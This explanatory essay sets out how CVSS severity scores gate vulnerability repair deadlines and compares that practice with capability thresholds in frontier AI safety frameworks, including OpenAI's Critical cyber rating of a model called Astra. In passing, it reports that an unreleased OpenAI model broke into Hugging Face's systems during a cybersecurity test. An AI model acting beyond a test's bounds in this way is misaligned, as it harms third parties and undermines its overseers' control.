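# What vulnerability severity scoring teaches about threshold-based AI capability gating

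## How a software vulnerability gets its severity score

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an attacker read data, change it or interrupt a service. Large organisations find more of these flaws than they can repair at once, and most use a severity score to help rank them. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US-based non-profit that supports computer security incident response teams, owns the standard, whose first version appeared in 2004. Regulators and industry bodies later attached consequences to the score. If a flaw scores above a certain threshold, the system's owner has to fix it by a deadline or fails an audit.

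A rule of this kind is a gate, which allows, delays or blocks an action depending on whether a measurement passes a set line. AI developers now use gates too. Some have committed to hold back a new model, or to release it only with stronger safeguards, once tests show that it has reached a capability threshold, a described level of ability such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon. Others let an AI agent act on its own unless a severity label marks the action as too dangerous. Both practices are new, but software security has used scores and thresholds for about two decades. Its record offers evidence on whether raters agree, whether scores predict harm, whether scores change after publication and how much context one number can convey. Interpreting that record requires some knowledge of how scores are produced.

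### From report to public record

Suppose a researcher discovers that a company's remote-access server will run any command sent in a specially written network request, with no password. The researcher would usually make the flaw public by reporting it to the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which has kept a public dictionary of known flaws since 1999. The non-profit MITRE Corporation maintains the dictionary, with sponsorship from the US Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency, CISA. Each flaw in the dictionary has its own identifier, such as CVE-2025-12383, and people in the field call the flaw itself "a CVE".

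NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* sets out the steps. The researcher contacts MITRE's assignment team or a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), which is authorized to issue identifiers. Many CNAs are software vendors, so the researcher may well be reporting the flaw to the company that made the faulty server. The CNA decides whether the report describes a real vulnerability and whether it covers one flaw or several. It can reserve an identifier while details are still missing or reject the report. The finished record must give the type of flaw, the vendor and the affected code. A vendor that disagrees can have the record marked as disputed, even after publication.

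The CNA may supply a CVSS score with the record. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document*, the organisation that maintains the product, or a third party working on its behalf, is expected to score the flaw, because vendors and security analysts usually know most about it. The vendor also has a commercial interest in how serious its own flaw looks. FIRST addresses this by requiring anyone who publishes a score to publish the individual judgements behind it.

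Within an hour of publication, the record usually appears in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US standards agency NIST runs. NIST's staff may then "enrich" it by tagging the references, classifying the type of weakness, listing the affected products and, if nobody has yet scored the flaw, scoring it. A second team member checks the result. The staff work only from public material. When a vendor announces a flaw but withholds details, the staff assume the worst for whatever is missing, and a flaw with no published details at all gets a 10.0, the highest possible score, according to NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics*. A 10.0 can therefore mean either that a flaw is devastating or that outsiders know almost nothing about it.

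Until April 2026, NIST aimed to enrich every CVE and added its own score even where the CNA had provided one. It stopped doing both because submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025 (NIST, 2026). Staff enriched nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but could not clear a backlog that dated from early 2024. They now prioritize flaws that attackers have already exploited, flaws in software the federal government uses, and flaws in "critical software", such as programs that run with elevated privileges. Other CVEs stay in the database at the lowest priority, and anyone can request enrichment by email.

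The flow of new CVEs has not slowed since. O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*, linked the growth to AI-assisted research and reported more than 67,000 new CVEs by mid-September, with a forecast of 96,000 for the year. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, reported that the count had passed 100,000 by 18 November. The CNA's score is therefore the only one the NVD shows for a growing share of flaws, and a low-priority flaw that arrives without a score may remain unscored.

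### The eight base metrics and the formula

Version 3.1 of CVSS, which NIST's staff still use alongside the newer version 4.0, starts with eight questions about the flaw. FIRST calls these questions the base metrics. The answers to seven of them have numerical weights, and the answer to the eighth, Scope, determines which of two versions of the scoring formula applies.

| Base metric | What the rater decides | Values and weights |
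|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | How close the attacker has to get | Network 0.85; Adjacent 0.62; Local 0.55; Physical 0.20 |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77; High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85; Low 0.62; High 0.27 (Low 0.68 and High 0.50 if Scope is Changed) |
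| User Interaction (UI) | Whether another person has to do something, such as open a file | None 0.85; Required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the damage reaches components under a different security authority | Unchanged; Changed |
| Confidentiality (C) | How much protected information the attacker can read | High 0.56; Low 0.22; None 0 |
| Integrity (I) | How much data the attacker can alter | High 0.56; Low 0.22; None 0 |
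| Availability (A) | How far the attacker can interrupt the service | High 0.56; Low 0.22; None 0 |

Scope records whether exploiting a flaw affects resources controlled by a different security authority. A security authority enforces access rules over a set of resources, as an operating system does, or a sandbox that confines a program. If a flaw inside the sandbox lets an attacker take over the machine outside it, Scope is Changed.

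FIRST also tells raters to assume that the attacker has already found the flaw and knows the target's general configuration and default defences. If the attack works only in a particular configuration, raters assume the target has that configuration, provided it is reasonable. They score impact as the worst outcome they are confident an attacker could achieve, which leaves room for judgement. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 User Guide* gives the example of two flaws that each reveal an administrator's password. In the first, a stranger on the internet obtains the password from a web server. The rater does not know whether the stranger has anywhere to use it, so only Confidentiality is High and the score is 7.5. In the second, a user with an ordinary account on the machine obtains the password and can log in again as administrator. All three impacts are High and the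 score is 7.8, even though far fewer people could carry out the attack.

The answers go into a short string called the vector, in which AV:N, for example, means that Attack Vector is Network. For the remote-access server, Attack Vector is Network, Attack Complexity is Low, and Privileges Required and User Interaction are both None. Scope is Unchanged, and all three impacts are High. This means that anyone on the internet can attack the server reliably, without an account or help from a user. The damage stays within one security authority, but the attacker can read, alter or shut down everything there.

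The formula, which NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* reproduces, turns the vector into two sub-scores and adds them:

- Impact base (ISS) = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)
- Impact, if Scope is Unchanged = 6.42 × ISS
- Impact, if Scope is Changed = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)^15
- Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
- Base score = Impact + Exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place

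If Scope is Changed, the sum is multiplied by 1.08 before the cap. If Impact is zero or less, the score is 0.

For the server, ISS is 1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44, or 0.915, and Impact is 6.42 times that, or 5.87. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89. The two add up to 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8.

Most people use a score's severity band rather than the raw number. In version 3.1, Critical starts at 9.0, High at 7.0 and Medium at 4.0, and any lower score above zero is Low. The server flaw scores 9.8, but changing one answer can move it out of the Critical band. The score drops to 8.8 if a user has to click on something first, or to 8.1 if instead the attack depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. As long as Scope is Unchanged, the formula produces a Critical score only when all four exploitability answers take their most severe value and at least two of the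 three impacts are High. Two raters who differ on a single answer can easily put the same flaw in different bands, and a later section covers how often they do.

### What FIRST claims for the score

The CVSS base score covers only the properties of a flaw that stay the same over time and across users' systems. It leaves out how exposed a system is, who might attack it, how much money a breach would cost and whether lives depend on the machine. FIRST advises against using CVSS alone to assess risk, and its version 3.1 guide includes the heading "CVSS Measures Severity, not Risk". FIRST added that statement after complaints that people were using the base score where they needed a fuller risk assessment. CVSS also rates flaws one at a time. Attackers often combine several, and FIRST offers guidance but no formal metric for such chains.

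Two optional groups of metrics in version 3.1 restore some of the missing context. The temporal metrics record whether working exploit code exists, whether the vendor has issued a fix, and how reliable the reports of the flaw are. If an official patch is available and there is no proven exploit code, the server's score drops from 9.8 to 8.5. The organisation that runs the software sets the environmental metrics. It can state how much confidentiality, integrity and availability matter for that system, and it can change the base answers to fit its own network. An organisation whose server is reachable only from the local network could change Attack Vector from Network to Adjacent, lowering the score to 8.8. Either adjustment takes the flaw out of the Critical band.

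In practice, the published score is usually the base score. NIST does not provide temporal or environmental values, and FIRST says that typically only the base metrics are published. It is up to each user to add the rest, separately for every flaw and every system.

Version 4.0, which FIRST released in 2023, calculates the score differently. It drops Scope and rates damage to the vulnerable system separately from damage to other systems. It adds a metric called Attack Requirements, for conditions in the target that an attack depends on, and splits User Interaction into None, Passive and Active, as Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists. It also replaces the weighted formula with a lookup table. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains that the designers grouped some 15 million possible vectors into 270 sets of roughly equal severity and had experts compare and rank the sets. A calculator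 grades a flaw's vector on six partial scales, and the six grades form what CERT/CC's *CVSS v4* calls a MacroVector. The calculator looks up the MacroVector's score in the table and lowers it slightly if the vector is milder than the worst in its set. The temporal group has become a "threat" group, which covers whether attackers have exploit code or are already using it. Under FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification for version 4.0, the threat metric defaults to its most severe value, as do the environmental metrics for how much confidentiality, integrity and availability matter. Filling these in can therefore lower the score but not raise it. An organisation can still raise the score by replacing a base answer with a more severe one that fits its own systems. A further group of supplemental metrics adds description without affecting the score. Translated into version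 4.0, with no damage to other systems, the server flaw scores 9.3.

Neither version estimates how likely an attack is. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives a daily estimate of the probability that someone will exploit a particular CVE within the next 30 days. FIRST manages it as a companion to CVSS, according to Wikipedia's entry *Exploit Prediction Scoring System*. Its developers announced the fifth version, due out on 15 June 2026, in Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*.

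CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* (KEV) is a public list of flaws that attackers have used against real targets. CISA set it up in 2021 through *BOD 22-01*, which ordered federal agencies to fix the listed flaws by set dates. The catalog is short compared with the CVE list, and 0dayNews' *Vulnerability Guides* recently counted 1,812 entries in it.

### How a band becomes a deadline

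CISA's *BOD 19-02*, a binding operational directive from 2019, used severity bands as gates. It required US federal civilian agencies to fix Critical vulnerabilities on systems reachable from the internet within 15 calendar days and High ones within 30. It set no deadline for Medium or Low. An agency running the faulty remote-access server would have had 15 days to fix it, or 30 if the flaw had needed a click from a user and so scored 8.8.

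CISA itself continuously scanned agencies' public internet addresses, and the deadline ran from the first scan that detected a flaw, even if the agency had not yet heard about it. CISA rated severity by the NVD's CVSS version 3.1 score, by an older CVSS version if there was no 3.1 score, and by the scanning tool's own rating if the NVD had no score. An agency that missed a deadline had three working days to return a plan stating what stood in the way, what it was doing in the meantime and when it expected to finish. Agencies could give a good reason for delay in the plan, and CISA considered such cases individually. An agency did not have to switch the system off after missing a deadline, but CISA could take the matter to its senior leadership.

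The directive replaced a 2015 directive that covered only critical flaws and allowed 30 days to fix them. CISA credits the older rule with a substantial fall in the number of critical vulnerabilities left open for more than 30 days. This is some evidence that tying a deadline to a severity band changes what agencies do. However, CISA issued the rule itself, and its claim is about how fast agencies patched, not how many attacks they avoided.

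In guidance on the directive, CISA called base scores alone "insufficient to drive prioritization" and urged agencies to look first at flaws in the KEV catalog and to apply environmental metrics where they could. It defended using the score anyway, arguing that the scans found only flaws that an outsider could reach over the internet. The rule's scope therefore already accounted for exposure, an important piece of context, so the score did not have to. CISA left the rest of the context to the agencies because it could not know the particulars of each one's systems.

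A gate like this also depends on which score it uses. Minimus, a supplier of hardened software images, cites CVE-2025-12383, which has a version 4.0 score of 9.4 from a CNA and a version 3 score of 7.4 in the NVD. Under CISA's order of preference, the 7.4 applied and the deadline was 30 days. An organisation that copied CISA's deadlines but preferred the newest version of CVSS would have had 15 days to fix the same flaw. CISA encouraged such copying. Its *Remediate Vulnerabilities for Internet-Accessible Systems* offered guidance based on the directive to state and local governments and to private owners of critical infrastructure. VPN Central's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities* reported that CISA replaced the directive in 2026 with rules that combine several risk signals.

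Private business has had a stricter gate for longer. The payment-card industry added CVSS to its data security standard, PCI DSS, in September 2007. As FIRST summarises the rule, merchants that process credit cards must show that none of their systems has a vulnerability with a score of 4.0 or more. That threshold is the bottom of the Medium band, so a merchant fails with a 4.0 as well as with a 9.8. Even a flaw that lets anyone on the internet read a small amount of protected data, and do nothing else, can make a merchant fail. Under version 3.1, it scores 3.7 if Attack Complexity is rated High and 5.3 if it is rated Low, so the merchant's result depends on that one judgement.

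FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for US federal use, has required cloud companies to use the NVD's base score, where one exists, as a vulnerability's "original risk rating", according to the wording quoted in Risk Based Prioritization's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)*. The rule makes the base score the starting point for rating risk, although according to FIRST's guide the score does not measure risk.

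## How AI companies and governments gate model releases

AI developers wrote the first rules for gating their own models, whereas CISA imposed its repair deadlines on other agencies. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. Other developers then adopted similar policies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed twelve such policies. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development.

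### From threat scenario to decision

Under these policies, if a model can do a certain thing, the company must take certain precautions or stop. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy matched each capability level with a set of required protections, and Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place before a model reached the next level.

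Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, starts with threat scenarios, the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm. The company works out the minimum abilities a model would need for such a path and defines that minimum as a Critical Capability Level (CCL). Staff then test how close a model is to the CCL. They try to give it the software tools and computing power that later users are likely to add, because a model tested without them may look weaker than it is.

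A model can improve between full assessments, so Google DeepMind also sets an "alert threshold" that leaves a safety margin before the CCL. When a model reaches the alert threshold, experts assess how close it is to the CCL and plan a response. They usually apply safeguards, but if they find that the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable, they may adjust the alert threshold instead.

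The company may then deploy a model that has reached no CCL. If a model has reached a CCL for misuse, the company has to judge whether the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable, and support that judgement with a safety case, a structured argument that deployment is safe enough. The gate therefore depends on two judgements, one about the model's abilities and one about the safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs.

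### The first model to reach Critical

OpenAI first applied its Critical level for cybersecurity in the summer of 2026, to a model called Astra. A model reaches that level if it can find previously unknown flaws, or zero-days, in many well-defended critical systems and write working attack code for them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

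On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on early tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. Without waiting for a firm finding, it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. NIST's staff similarly assume the worst about a software flaw when a vendor has withheld its details.

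Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. The threshold was only part of the reason, because another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. It is hard to tell how much OpenAI would have paused because of the threshold alone.

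OpenAI made the firm determination on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attack code for known flaws. Because those flaws might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 high-severity flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on it than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI also worked with experts to test Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra built a browser attack that ran commands on the host computer once someone opened a web file, and it combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

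OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, having concluded that the new safeguards were sufficient, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). In tests where people tried to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. Reaching the top level delayed parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks and restricted who could use its strongest abilities, but did not keep the model off the market.

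### Capability, risk and training compute

OpenAI's levels are capability thresholds. A risk threshold limits how much harm people will accept, given how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. A training-compute threshold is based on the number of calculations used to train the model. The difference between capability and risk resembles FIRST's distinction between severity and risk.

In the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, companies promised to define risk thresholds, the points at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. In practice, they mostly use capability thresholds. A developer can test whether a model writes working attack code, but it is much harder to estimate how many people would use the model for attacks, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do. Anterola and colleagues propose using estimates of expected harm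 to decide where to set a capability threshold. The section on alternatives to a single threshold covers their model.

Compute is the easiest of the three to measure, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. A common rule of thumb is to multiply six operations by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would take about 10^25 operations. But compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, because a developer with better methods can produce the same ability with fewer operations.

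### Comparing the cyber thresholds

OpenAI's current wording dates from April 2025, Google DeepMind's version 3.1 from April 2026 and Anthropic's version 3.4 from July 2026. The table compares the three companies' commitments on cyberattacks.

| Developer and level | What the model has to do | When safeguards are required |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", including by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Before deployment |
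| OpenAI, Critical | Develop working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | During development and before deployment |
| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | Provide "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale" | Protection against theft of the model during development; other safeguards before external release |
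| Anthropic | No cyber threshold in version 3.0 of its policy | No trigger |

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy listed the ability to greatly enhance or automate destructive cyberattacks as a possible danger, but Anthropic wrote that the exact threshold and the required safeguards were still unclear. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped the category without settling either question. Anthropic still tests its models' cyber abilities, but Anterola and colleagues point out that the policy does not commit it to any safeguard if the results are alarming. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has gone through four more versions since then. Anterola and colleagues published their comparison after the latest of these but based it on version 3.0.

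OpenAI's wording may also change soon. Axios reported in August that the company was rewriting its framework (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026), but OpenAI still used the existing definition when it rated Astra a few weeks later.

Under that definition, a Critical model can write exploits for software flaws "of all severity levels", but the definition does not specify a severity scale. Anyone applying it has to decide which flaws count as severe, and different vulnerability scoring systems can put the same flaw in different bands.

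The main difference between OpenAI and Google DeepMind is that OpenAI measures a model's abilities, while Google DeepMind measures how much expected harm the model would add compared with a world without generative AI.

A hypothetical model that can, without human help, find and exploit flaws in the software that small online shops use would meet OpenAI's High level, because it automates the discovery and exploitation of relevant vulnerabilities. Whether it meets Google DeepMind's level depends on how much more damage criminals would do to those shops with it. Suppose that without generative AI, criminals attempt 10,000 break-ins a year, succeed in 5% of them and cause $50,000 of damage each time, or $25 million in total. With the model, they attempt 12,000 and succeed in 6%, which raises the total by $11 million to $36 million. Google DeepMind gives no figure for "severe scale", but this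 increase is far below the $1 billion in damage from a single incident used in California's law on catastrophic AI risk, which can serve as a rough yardstick.

If hospitals ran the same software and an average break-in cost $5 million, the model would add $1.1 billion of damage a year with the same number of attempts and the same success rates. Its abilities are the same in both cases, and OpenAI would rate it High in both, but Google DeepMind could reach opposite conclusions about the two cases.

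Conversely, a model might meet Google DeepMind's threshold but not OpenAI's High. For example, a model that only gives advice might help one skilled group bring down a power grid. That could add severe expected harm without automating an attack or helping criminals carry out more attacks.

Anterola and colleagues consider the two levels close enough for a common minimum standard, because both concern models that give meaningful help with large attacks on defended targets. They find no equivalent to OpenAI's Critical level at the other two companies. Any agreed standard would also need regular review. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes an emerging consensus on core cyber thresholds in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), but calls clear thresholds "inherently difficult" to establish because new flaws keep appearing while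 vendors repair old ones.

The companies also differ in what they must do once a model reaches a level. For misuse levels such as the cyber one, Google DeepMind requires deployment safeguards only before an external release. During internal use and further development, the cyber level requires only that the company protect the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. OpenAI also requires safeguards during development if a model is rated Critical. Safeguards at this stage matter because a model can do damage before release, as the Hugging Face breach showed. Google DeepMind does have safeguards for high-risk internal use, but they apply when a model reaches other levels, which cover its ability to speed up AI research or evade human oversight.

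Google DeepMind's decision can also depend on its competitors. If another company has already released an equally capable model with weak protections, Google DeepMind may conclude that its own release adds little risk. This reasoning makes sense for a single release, but if every developer followed it, the least careful company could lower the standard for all of them. Google DeepMind writes that its protections will be effective for society only if all relevant organisations provide similar ones.

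### What the law requires

Legislators have mostly used compute to decide which models and developers a law covers, and left capability thresholds to the companies. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its provider can show otherwise. The provider has to notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can also classify a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk. Exceeding the threshold does not block a release, although the Commission can restrict or recall a model.

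California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework and explaining the thresholds they use to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a material contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It does not specify which abilities a model must have before a developer holds it back, but the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework. This makes voluntary promises partly enforceable once they are published, and gives developers a reason to word them cautiously.

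OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company meets the Californian law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It has its own risk tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of the company's approach.

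The US federal government has no statutory capability threshold for releasing a model. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order expressly ruled out a licensing requirement. The same month, the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 (covered in a later section).

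### How far the levels resemble severity bands

OpenAI's first framework had four risk levels named Low, Medium, High and Critical, like the severity bands in CVSS. The second kept only High and Critical. According to the commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the lower two had arguably served no function as gates, because every new model was at least Low and everyone accepted the release of Medium ones. They had still helped outsiders judge how far a model was from danger. CVSS keeps its lower bands even where no deadline depends on them, so users can still see whether a flaw scored 2.0 or 6.9.

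Both systems sort cases into a few ordered categories without defining the distance between them, so Critical is worse than High, but not by any fixed amount. Both also rely on verbal definitions that leave room for interpretation. A CVSS rater must decide whether an attack depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, and OpenAI's staff must decide what counts as a "reasonably hardened" target. In both systems, crossing a threshold triggers an action chosen in advance.

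The action that a threshold triggers is less precisely defined for AI models than for software vulnerabilities. CISA's directive required a repair within a fixed number of days. Google DeepMind may wait until a model has reached a capability level to choose specific safeguards, and it acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

Anyone with a flaw's CVSS vector can recalculate the score and see which metric value they disagree with. AI developers have no equivalent formula for turning benchmark scores and expert opinions into a capability level. OpenAI published some of its evidence on Astra but no rule for weighting the results, so an outsider who disagreed with the rating would find it harder to say where the reasoning went wrong.

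Another difference is that CISA's gate split the work among several bodies, while an AI developer writes the threshold, tests the model, decides whether it has reached the threshold and judges the safeguards. The developer also loses revenue if its decision delays a release. Outside testers may contribute evidence, but the company makes the decision. A software vendor that scores its own flaws has a similar conflict of interest, but it did not set CISA's deadlines.

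Confirming that the problem is solved is also harder for AI models than for software flaws. After an agency installed a patch, another scan could usually show whether the flaw was gone. AI safeguards leave a model's dangerous abilities in place and are meant to stop people, or the model itself, from using them. A developer therefore has to keep looking for ways around those safeguards after release, and a new workaround can undermine the judgement that allowed the release.

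## The main views on severity thresholds and where they part

People who write, run or study these gates disagree about what the gates should be based on. Some defend fixed bands despite their errors. Others would decide from the circumstances of each case, such as whether attackers are already using a flaw, or from an estimate of how likely and how bad the harm would be. Some also argue that software flaws and AI models differ too much for CVSS to be a useful guide.

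### The case for fixed bands

Before CVSS, the organisations that rated flaws used incompatible scales. CERT/CC, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, scored them from 0 to 180, while Microsoft and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, each had its own system. A manager could not easily tell whether a 90 from CERT/CC was more urgent than Microsoft's top rating. Mell, Scarfone and Romanosky (2007), in *The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)*, argued that a common scale would let an organisation run a single policy for all its software and hardware. They compared such a policy to a service-level agreement that would state how quickly staff must check and repair each flaw.

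A common scale also saves work. CVSS is free to use, and once a vendor scores a flaw, its customers don't have to score it themselves. The vector accompanies the score, so customers can check the vendor's reasoning. An auditor can check whether a company met its deadlines from the scores and repair dates alone, without judging whether each decision was wise.

The main argument for thresholds in AI is that they commit people before they know what they will have to give up. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that without predefined thresholds, decisions about safety measures may become more ad hoc. Thresholds set before development also give developers and regulators time to prepare, which matters for biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks because safeguards against them may take a long time to build. The Forum prefers capability thresholds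 for now, as a compromise between compute thresholds and risk thresholds, but concedes that they can miss how people will use a model after release. The Forum represents companies that write their own thresholds, so its support is better evidence of what developers will accept than of what would keep the public safe.

In late 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts from government, business, academia and civil society to respond to 98 statements for their *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025). The experts generally agreed that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds, that governments should be able to enforce them and that AI companies should not set them alone. Some doubted that thresholds were the right tool, though the survey did not ask about this directly, and Schuett and colleagues caution that their questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable.

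Defenders of CVSS accept that a base score can be wrong for a particular system. The vendor does not know where customers will install a product, so it assumes a reasonable worst case. CVSS SIG maintains the standard, and its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* compares a device in a high-security government facility with the same device providing public Wi-Fi at a music festival. Each owner is supposed to correct the score for their own system. The flaw in the remote-access server described earlier scores 9.3 under version 4.0, 8.7 behind a firewall that keeps outsiders away, and 7.7 if an intrusion prevention system also recognises the attack. The owner can record the reason for each change and have a manager approve it, so an auditor can still follow the decision.

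The argument depends on users making these corrections, and on regulators accepting the adjusted score.

### The case for deciding from context

Some of the sharpest criticism of CVSS comes from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, home to CERT/CC. According to TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*, researchers there thought CVSS might be doing more harm than good and argued that too many organisations used base scores to determine their own risk. Manion and several colleagues later developed Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a decision tree that leads to an action instead of a score.

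Spring, Householder and colleagues (2021), in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*, start from the premise that "Decisions are not numbers." A number can sometimes settle a decision. Parents take a child with a temperature of 40.5°C to hospital because they have a good thermometer and people agree on what the reading means. Spring and colleagues argue that vulnerability management lacks both the data and the agreement on how to measure.

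Spring and colleagues illustrate the problem with a flaw that scores 8.9. The designers of CVSS meant scores to be accurate to within half a point. If errors follow a normal distribution, Spring and colleagues calculate, the flaw has a 60% chance of being High and a 40% chance of being Critical. Treating half a point as one standard deviation gives roughly these figures, because the Critical line at 9.0 is then a fifth of a standard deviation above the score, and about 42% of the distribution lies beyond it. Under CISA's 2019 directive, the flaw's rating decided whether an agency had 15 days or 30 to fix it.

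Their second objection is that a single score does not account for who is deciding. A company that writes a patch faces a different choice from a company that installs it, and an airline has different priorities from a firm that makes word processors. SSVC therefore gives each group its own decision tree, and anyone who changes a tree should document the reason. Severity remains an input, but exploitation and the setting of the vulnerable system, which CVSS treats as optional additions, become central.

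Spring and colleagues also complained that nobody had justified the CVSS formula, either formally or with data. Version 4.0, released two years later, partly addresses this by basing scores on experts' rankings of groups of flaws, though these rankings reflect opinions about severity rather than records of harm. SSVC had a similar gap when Spring and colleagues proposed it, and they called their decision trees hypotheses that needed testing before anyone relied on them.

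CISA adopted much of this reasoning in June 2026. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), which replaced the directive based on severity bands, sets the urgency of a repair by four questions:

- Can outsiders reach the affected system?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control?

CISA argues that attackers may use AI to exploit flaws sooner after a patch appears, so agencies should not treat all flaws and systems equally. It wants them to repair the most dangerous flaws quickly and put off the rest. CISA publishes the answers to the last three questions for every CVE, so each agency only has to work out whether its own system is exposed. This partly answers the objection that context takes too much work to collect.

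The new rule is still a gate, because it attaches deadlines to categories that CISA defined in advance. Its question about control is also a simple measure of severity. Supporters of fixed bands and supporters of context therefore agree on more than their criticism of each other suggests. They disagree about how much information about a particular system is needed to set a deadline.

### The case for probability and expected harm

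A list of exploited flaws can warn defenders only after an attack has happened somewhere, whereas the developers of EPSS wanted to forecast exploitation. In *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, Edwards, Roytman and colleagues (2019) objected that security teams set priorities using a mixture of subjective expert opinion, severity scores and incomplete data, and proposed an open, data-driven model instead. One of them, Sasha Romanosky, had also co-written the 2007 report in favour of CVSS. According to *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), which covers a later version of the model, CVSS originally inspired EPSS.

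A team that can repair only 100 flaws this month will prevent more attacks if it picks the 100 that attackers are most likely to use. However, the likelihood of an attack is only one part of risk. FIRST's *What is EPSS?* gives an admittedly oversimplified formula, Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Impact, and places EPSS under threat alone.

Suppose a company estimates that an attack on a test machine has a 40% chance of happening and would do $5,000 in damage, while an attack on its payroll database has a 2% chance and would do $1 million in damage. The expected losses are $2,000 and $20,000. The company would fix the test machine first if it ranked repairs by probability, and the database first if it ranked them by expected harm. Ranking by expected harm is better if the damage estimates are roughly right, but EPSS does not provide those estimates.

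Supporters of forecasts and supporters of decision trees disagree about the use of numbers. Spring and colleagues rule out most machine learning for these decisions because people cannot follow how it reaches a result, and EPSS is a machine-learning model. Some practitioners would use both. In Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to “patch smarter”*, Thorsten Rosendahl of Cisco Talos, a threat-research group, argues that agencies should also consider a flaw's EPSS score when they apply CISA's new directive.

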